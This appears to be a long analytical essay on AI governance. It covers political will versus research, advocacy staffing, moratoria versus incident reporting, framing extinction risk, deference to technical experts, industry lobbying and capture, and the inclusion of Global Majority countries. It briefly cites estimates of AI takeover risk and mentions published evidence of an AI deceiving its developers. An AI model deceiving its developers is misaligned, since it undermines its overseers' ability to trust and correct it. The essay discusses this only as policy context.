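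### Is political will or research the bottleneck?

In a second essay, published shortly before the Hugging Face disclosure, Segerie argues that AI governance mainly lacks political will and that more research won't create it. Companies already know of many safety measures they don't use. The highest score in one set of ratings by SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses developers' risk management, was 35%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the industry would have scored 59%.

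Segerie also thinks that most officials have never had a serious conversation about the worst risks. Of 1,534 written submissions to the UN's dialogue on AI, about 7% raised concerns related to loss of control, and fewer than 1% explicitly discussed extinction or something comparable. A single meeting probably won't change anyone's mind. Ten-minute doorstep conversations with voters are among the most effective persuasion methods that researchers have tested, and even they shift attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations.

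Segerie cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, to show what political will could achieve. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% if companies and governments continue roughly as they are, and at 7% under an international slowdown with real enforcement. He later raised the second figure to 19%, which lowers the estimated cut in risk from 84% to 58%. That would still be a large reduction. But these are one person's guesses. Greenblatt stresses that the benefit depends heavily on how well governments carry out the plan, and working out how to do that well is partly a research problem.

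#### Counting researchers and advocates

Segerie wants the field to move people from research into advocacy, and relies on an estimate that the United States has 3.6 AI governance researchers for every advocate. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a small advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, made the estimate in 2025 using organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He sorted people by job title, divided managers and support staff between the two categories, and counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates.

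The count left out government employees, most professors, technical alignment researchers, Green-Lowe's own ten staff, and 22 people at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Counting Epoch's people as researchers would raise the ratio to 4.0, while counting all ten of Green-Lowe's staff as advocates would lower it to 3.1. Some researchers also do a little advocacy. Green-Lowe adjusted for this and got about 180 researchers to 65 advocates, or 2.8 to one. These figures are hard for others to check because Green-Lowe didn't publish the list of names. Green-Lowe also had a stake in the result, since the centre had failed to get money from most of the field's large donors.

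The figure for the ratio of researchers to advocates is probably about right, but it doesn't show what the ratio should be. Green-Lowe compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor is very useful to a thousand carpenters, but two carpenters don't need five surveyors. The comparison works for papers that only advocates would use, but less well for a good draft rule, which an official can use directly, as may have happened with the American compute threshold.

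#### The case for having plans ready

The main counter-argument is that political will may rise suddenly after a crisis, and governments will then need plans that work. The failure to agree on a complete nuclear test ban around 1960, when seismologists could not yet reliably verify one, supports this. Advocacy without a plan can also backfire. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, warns that people who become alarmed but have nothing specific to ask for may join the race to build AI instead, as the founders of OpenAI did.

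Segerie replies that basic verification methods are already good enough to start using, and that a crisis helps only if officials understand what they are seeing. For years, many safety researchers expected that evidence of an AI deceiving its developers would stop development, but when Anthropic published such evidence, experts soon began arguing about whether it counted.

Events since then partly support both sides. The Hugging Face break-in got governments' attention faster than years of advocacy had, but they mostly adopted the obvious measures. This may be because too few officials understood the more specialised ideas, as Segerie would expect, or because those ideas weren't ready. For example, nobody had built a working system of network taps by September 2026, so no lawmaker could have ordered one.

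Whether political will is enough to put a proposal into practice depends on the proposal. Governments could already require companies to report AI incidents, and lack only the will. They also lack some of the equipment needed for a limit on AI training that China and the United States could both check. Building that equipment takes years, so waiting for political support before starting would be a mistake. Some of the research Segerie recommends would help, including work on turning general support into precise requirements.

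### Modest requests or a full moratorium?

Segerie worries that campaigners who demand a moratorium neglect less demanding measures that could pass, such as transparency rules and compulsory incident reports. The best reason to start with these is that they also produce evidence. A government that receives reports of every serious failure will know sooner if it needs to do more, and will already have an office that deals with the subject. The study of American cities suggests that having such an office would help, because officials find it much easier to change something they already do.

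Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, rejects this approach. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti argues that if superintelligence would be uncontrollable, reaching it more slowly doesn't remove the danger. On this view, a government that adopts a few reporting rules may believe it has dealt with the problem. A ban is also easier to explain than a system of thresholds and audits, and no government will adopt a ban if even the people who think it necessary ask for something else.

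Miotti's argument is strong if the premise is true, but a delay would still be valuable if researchers could use the time to make such systems controllable. A group that asks for a ban can also lose allies. ControlAI, for example, doesn't support moratoriums on new data centres because they don't deal with the risk of extinction. This position is consistent, but it keeps the group apart from a much larger popular movement.

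The British committee's report fits either theory. The MPs took up incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which are typical modest requests. They also asked for a power to pause training, which might have seemed extreme if other MPs hadn't just proposed a ban. Both camps could accept García Martínez's practical advice to decide in advance which parts of a proposal are essential and give way on the rest. In the MIRI draft, the limits on training and the inspections are essential, but the exact number of chips allowed in an unregistered cluster could change.

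Lawmakers also need something they can do themselves. One interrupted García Martínez halfway through a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A single MP can't negotiate a treaty with China but can ask a minister a question or propose an amendment. In March 2026, Sobel and other MPs proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI models in an emergency. The government later rejected the idea of a "kill switch".

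### Should researchers mention extinction?

More than a hundred politicians signed ControlAI's statement about extinction, although many advisers had thought that politicians would never support one. Staff and MPs had told ControlAI the same when they first saw the text. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* presents the signatures as proof that the experts who advised caution were wrong. They show at least that the word "extinction" doesn't put off every politician.

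Being frank about the reason for a rule is also practical, because an official who doesn't know the reason can't defend the rule when it becomes inconvenient or adapt it when the technology changes. This matters particularly for compute thresholds, which make little sense to anyone who doesn't know what they are supposed to prevent.

The best argument for leaving extinction out is that mentioning it does little to make the public act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Social Change Lab, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of how far each harm moved people to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. The essay also describes how British law on online safety grew out of public anger over the death of the teenager Molly Russell, and now covers far more than the harm that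 prompted it.

These findings are compatible with ControlAI's results, as the essay acknowledges. An MP has half an hour with an expert, a chance to ask questions and a professional interest in national security, unlike someone deciding whether to sign a petition. Another experiment cited in the essay, with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, found that reading about existential risk didn't reduce concern about more immediate harms, so campaigners can probably talk about both.

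Deciding whether to name a risk is harder in diplomacy, where a proposal may have to satisfy officials who think the risk is absurd. Segerie describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which had supported the call for red lines. The organisations worried that officials would dismiss the whole document if it named a risk those officials didn't believe in, so it named none. CeSIA spent two weeks considering whether to sign, then sent its own submission that spelled out the risks.

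The cautious groups may have judged their readers correctly, but the reason for a rule also affects what it covers. Governments that worry about water and electricity will regulate where companies build data centres. That could leave developers free to train the same models elsewhere, which would do nothing to prevent the danger these groups had in mind.

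## How much authority should technical experts have?

An adviser whom officials trust can influence the law without being elected. Reuel and colleagues make a good case that lawmakers need technical help, because they have imposed duties that nobody could reliably carry out. But officials who need experts' help don't have to let them make the decisions. Critics object that technical experts know too little about the wider effects of a rule, that many work for the companies concerned, that they disagree with each other, and that they come from too few countries.

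### Understanding a model isn't enough

In May 2023 the US Senate held two hearings on AI. At one, senators asked Sam Altman of OpenAI and two other witnesses from the field how to regulate it. At the other, most witnesses urged the government to hire more technologists. *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (Mittelsteadt, 2023) argues that both hearings showed too much deference to technologists. Rules on AI affect wages, schools, copyright and the courts, and a computer science degree doesn't teach anyone to weigh those effects. Yet officials keep relying on technologists. On the White House's National AI Advisory Committee, 22 of the 26 members were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives.

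Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist then at the free-market Mercatus Center, bases the argument mainly on one example. Congress set up a task force to plan a shared supply of computing power and data for researchers, and required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. The aim was to help people outside the largest companies, who supposedly couldn't afford to compete. Whether they could is a question for economists. The task force's 104-page report explained in detail how to run the resource, but included only two paragraphs on the problem it was meant to solve. Mittelsteadt cites market research suggesting that computing costs usually weren't much of a barrier.

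That last claim doesn't hold for frontier models. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites a forecast that training one would cost $1 billion by 2027. But the criticism of the task force still applies, because its members should have examined the problem even if they were right about it. Mittelsteadt doesn't conclude that governments can do without technologists, and cites a survey in which 87% of federal leaders reported significant gaps in their agencies' AI resources.

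The best reply is from two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). In *Tech policy is only frustrating 90% of the time*, they point out that politicians aren't experts on medicine or nuclear power either. Politicians rely on their staff and on agencies, which employ some technical experts and are hiring more. Much of the law already covers harms such as fraud and discrimination, whatever technology is involved. On this view, officials can take technical advice without letting the experts make the decisions.

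Narayanan and Kapoor, with colleagues at Stanford and MIT, checked six government laws, codes and proposals against a list of 100 facts that a developer could disclose about a model. Forty-three of the facts were required by at least one of the six, but the requirements often didn't specify how to report the numbers. An engineer can specify that without deciding how much companies should disclose.

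This reply is more convincing for consumer protection than for a treaty on superintelligence. A lawyer at a trade regulator has seen many deceptive advertisements, but no official has experience of superintelligence to check an expert's warning against. Technical details can also involve political choices. For instance, lowering a compute threshold makes more companies pay for tests.

A sensible division of authority would let experts decide how to count training compute and estimate how often a test will miss a dangerous model, and let governments decide how much risk to accept and who should bear the cost. The Montreal Protocol works roughly this way. The MIRI draft gives experts more power, because the head of its technical body could tighten limits alone in an emergency. There might not be time for a vote in a real emergency, but this power would let one unelected person stop lawful work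 around the world for a month.

### Companies have much of the expertise

Mittelsteadt counts executives as technologists, which mixes up narrow training with conflicts of interest. Conflicts of interest are the more serious problem, because a company's mistakes are likely to favour the company, while an expert with narrow training could be wrong in any direction.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. Of 97 meetings, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics or research institutes. Google alone had ten. Members of the European Parliament reported another 277 meetings on AI, two-thirds of them with industry. The campaign group published these figures in November, so they don't cover the whole year.

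Companies could also put more work into each contact. Meta sent governments a 134-page document laid out like the negotiators' working table, with its preferred wording in the column for the agreed text. Microsoft wanted the negotiators to remove references to independent experts.

Access doesn't guarantee success, though. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that large technology companies had mostly prevented the rules it wanted for general-purpose models, but that was before negotiators agreed on a text in December, and the final Act does regulate those models. The imbalance also isn't limited to AI. According to Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access?*, the Commission that took office in December 2024 had held only 16% of its meetings, on all subjects, with civil society.

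In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied a US Senate subcommittee's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. The participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and they used their accounts of AI's past and future to argue for particular kinds of regulation.

#### When does influence become capture?

Political scientists speak of "regulatory capture" when an industry bends regulation to its own ends. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use the term only when industry influence leads to a policy that goes against the public interest. By this definition, 84 meetings alone aren't capture. Wei and colleagues consider some industry involvement desirable, because companies know things regulators need to know.

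In one interview study, 17 experts from universities, government and civil society discussed how AI companies influence American policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer attention towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The counts reflect what well-informed people worry about, but don't measure how often companies succeed. The concern about universities is especially relevant to researchers who write rules, because an academic who appears independent may rely on a company for money or computing power.

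Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, go further and accuse governments of complicity. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, their examples include former policymakers who joined AI companies and public officials who own shares in regulated companies.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US government consultations related to AI. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups had more than twice as many citations as those from businesses, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. This is some evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was preprints, papers that hadn't yet passed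 peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

Anyone can submit a public comment, so companies probably have their smallest advantage there. Tran and colleagues note that companies have far more influence through lobbying, congressional testimony and the media. A company can also make claims about its own unreleased model without citing sources, and outsiders cannot check them.

Some writers treat regulatory capture as a reason to regulate less. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who act hastily against technological threats may expose the public to the longer-lasting threat of capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would also face pressure from teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, whom AI threatens. It also argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for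 rules to keep out competitors. That may be true, but the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mainly feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none at all.

The strongest answer to the objection is that governments need more technical experts of their own. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, Von Knebel argues that regulators need the industry's knowledge, and that those with the fewest staff depend on it most. A regulator that can run its own tests doesn't have to rely on a company's claims. But experts outside industry have interests too. For example, donors to a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence expect it to conclude that superintelligence is alarming.

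### Experts disagree about the danger

Some experts have predicted that AI will replace all human labour by 2027, while others consider it an important but normal technology. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) cites this disagreement and notes that experts disagree most about extreme risks. A minister who claims to follow "the experts" on those risks has therefore chosen some experts over others.

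It's easy to choose which research to rely on without admitting it. Tran and colleagues cite a study of the scientific papers used by congressional committees and think tanks aligned with the two main American parties. Only 5% of the papers were cited by both sides, yet each side could truthfully say that it had consulted the research.

Averaging experts' estimates doesn't help much. If one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and another puts it at 0.1%, the average is about 10%, which neither of them believes. A government would do better to find out why they disagree.

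It also helps to know what kind of advice an expert is giving. Tran and colleagues borrow a distinction between an "issue advocate", who offers evidence for a preferred policy, and an "honest broker", who tries to widen the range of options. The MIRI team are openly advocates, while the UN's scientific panel is closer to a broker because it leaves recommendations to others. Both roles are legitimate, but an official who mistakes an advocate for a broker may never hear about other options.

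How much the disagreement matters depends on the rule. Compulsory incident reporting imposes a small enough burden to make sense on either adviser's estimate, but a ten-year halt to frontier training would make sense only to someone whose estimate is much closer to 20%. Bommasani also argues that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to study it. Experts on openly available models, for instance, disagree about how dangerous those models are but broadly agree that the right measure is the risk they add to what already exists.

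Agreement of this kind is a good basis for rules on testing and disclosure, but it's less useful for a treaty whose burdens are justified only by a high estimate of the danger. A government that signs such a treaty should say publicly whose estimate it has accepted and why.

### Most proposals come from a few countries

American and European researchers have written most of the draft limits on AI, but the limits would affect people everywhere. Under the MIRI draft, for instance, a Kenyan university with a small cluster of chips might have to move them to a monitored data centre if Kenya joined, and would have trouble buying more if it didn't.

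Okolo and Raji use the term "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have been economically and socially marginalised. They argue that others usually write AI agreements before inviting these countries to sign. One example is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, the first binding international treaty on AI. As of July 2025, no Global Majority country had signed it.

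But Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had all taken part in the negotiations, and none of them had signed. This suggests that taking part isn't enough to make a country adopt the result. Or their governments may just have been slow, since the convention had been open for signature for less than a year.

Authors from other regions would probably choose different problems. The African Union's 2024 strategy on AI, which dozens of experts from the continent helped shape, covers electronic waste, data centres' water use and the loss of indigenous knowledge. A limit on training compute might slow the growth of data centres, but it would not address the other concerns.

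Supporters of limiting negotiations to a few countries usually argue that only a few can build frontier models. On this view, an agreement between the United States and China would remove most of the danger, and each additional negotiator would delay the agreement. They also argue that if the danger is human extinction, preventing it would benefit people in Lagos as much as people in San Francisco.

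That is a strong argument for letting two countries agree on training limits first, but a weak one for letting them decide alone who may buy chips and whose buildings inspectors may enter. Those rules burden countries that create little of the danger and, as chip smuggling shows, they won't work without those countries' help.

### What would the remedies fix?

Researchers have proposed several ways to make expert advice more trustworthy. Each deals with part of the problem.

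| Remedy | Objection it mainly answers | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Build consensus at a scientific conference | Experts disagree | Industry's influence and choices about cost and rights |
| Have AI researchers help lead arms control | Technical knowledge isn't enough | Secrecy and ties to defence companies |
| Disclose interests and meetings | Companies have too much influence | Unequal access |
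| Mix engineers, lawyers and diplomats | Technical knowledge isn't enough | Who chooses the members |
| Give Global Majority countries a larger role | Authors come from too few countries | Disagreement about priorities |

#### A consensus at NeurIPS

NeurIPS is a leading AI conference, with more than 16,000 people attending in person in 2024. Bommasani wants it to find out what AI researchers agree on and tell policymakers. The International AI Safety Report already summarises the evidence, but there was no established process for building a consensus when Bommasani made the proposal, which was before the UN created its panel.

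The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate its authors, who try to agree through discussion instead of voting. Where they can't, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to ranges of probability, and can record dissent. Governments then edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

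NeurIPS would start with three trials: a year-round working group, a special track for AI policy papers, and debates with surveys before and after. The topics Bommasani suggests are how to choose good safety tests and what regulatory thresholds should measure. Heim and Koessler disagree with Hooker about the second, so it would be a real test of the method.

The surveys seem the most useful part because they are cheap, and an official who knew how opinion was divided would find it harder to present one camp as the whole field. Consensus reports are riskier. Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that the IPCC's search for agreement favours outcomes scientists can estimate numerically and plays down extreme ones. An AI report with the same bias might omit the risks that treaty writers care about most.

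NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from the AI industry, which employs many of its attendees. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage these conflicts of interest much as it manages those among reviewers. That seems optimistic, because a reviewer with a conflict can pass one paper to someone else, but almost everyone who works for an AI company has a stake in where governments set a threshold. The conference would also do little for representation, because most Global Majority countries have few researchers at the leading AI conferences. Online participation would help those who can't get visas.

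#### AI researchers in arms control

Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role in research on military arms control, in partnership with diplomacy experts. The researchers would define dangerous behaviour and develop ways to detect it. They would also learn how arms-control specialists think about deterrence and verification. Both groups would agree on a set of facts and be open about where they disagreed.

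One of their examples shows why the partnership matters. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the system and declared a false alarm. He was right, because the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. An engineer who wanted a faster system might have removed the officer. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that rivals should insist on keeping people in charge of each other's weapons, because they have more to fear from a machine without compassion than from a person. Reaching that conclusion requires knowledge of how states behave, not just of machine learning.

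The proposal therefore answers the objection about deference fairly well, provided the diplomats have a real say. It does less to address conflicts of interest. Leading AI companies now have partnerships with defence contractors, so some of the people with the best understanding of frontier models work for businesses that profit from military sales.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Critics of arms control argue that openness can reveal weaknesses to an enemy, and Fujimoto and Benz admit that getting the major powers to open their military AI to outsiders looks almost impossible for now. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz are right that such setbacks make the problem more urgent, but that urgency hasn't made governments more willing to allow outside access.

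#### Disclosure of interests

Von Knebel recommends that regulators publish a record of every substantive meeting with the companies they oversee, including the topics discussed. Officials would have to wait at least two years before joining one of those companies. Regulators would also explain why they accepted or rejected each piece of advice, as Peru's telecommunications and energy regulators already do.

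Disclosure makes influence visible, and Corporate Europe Observatory could count the Commission's meetings only because records of them existed. But publishing the meetings didn't make them any more balanced. For that, regulators would also have to offer meetings to other people, and in some cases pay them to prepare. Canada's energy regulator gives money to individuals and non-profit groups so that they can take part in its hearings.

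The evidence for making regulators wait before they join industry is mixed. Von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later work in industry become friendlier to it in their last year of office, but other studies find that companies often prefer to hire the tougher regulators. A waiting period could also put off good candidates, and public bodies that already struggle to recruit AI specialists might lose more from a long one than they gained.

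Publishing the reasons for a decision would also help when experts disagree, because readers could see whose advice an official had rejected. It wouldn't make the advisers better at judging costs or rights.

#### Mixed teams

The obvious answer to Mittelsteadt is for engineers to write proposals with lawyers, economists and diplomats, who might have caught the legal gaps in the MIRI draft and questioned its inspection procedure.

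The number of experts from each field matters in such a team, because a small minority can make the team look balanced without being able to change the outcome. Von Knebel describes an expert group that wrote ethics guidelines on AI for the EU. Only four of its 52 members were ethicists, and one participant complained of the group's "extreme industrial weight". The group removed its proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens, and industry representatives welcomed the more "positive vision" that resulted.

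Adding professions can also bring in new interests, because lawyers and doctors may have jobs to protect from AI. This is a reason to have every member disclose their interests, including those who don't work in technology. Mittelsteadt also suggests training people already in government. The US State Department has tried this by assigning diplomats to study a particular technology for several years. Such diplomats would depend less on companies and campaigners.

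#### A larger role for Global Majority countries

Okolo and Raji recommend regional centres for AI policy in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta, along with money for research and travel. They want Global Majority countries to help write technical standards from the start, including standards for places with poor internet connections. They also propose rotating the leadership of international bodies, as the G7 and G20 do.

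Standards are the most promising place to begin, because a country without a frontier developer can still point out that a rule assumes equipment it lacks. Rotating leadership would suit a UN forum, but the United States and China seem very unlikely to accept it for an agreement on their own data centres.

Wider participation would also shift agreements towards help with developing and using AI, which governments put first in their submissions to the UN dialogue. Such help gives researchers who fear a catastrophe something to offer, though they may regard it as a distraction. A country with no frontier developers gains little directly from a cap on training, but it might agree to register its chips and admit inspectors in return for computing power and trained staff.
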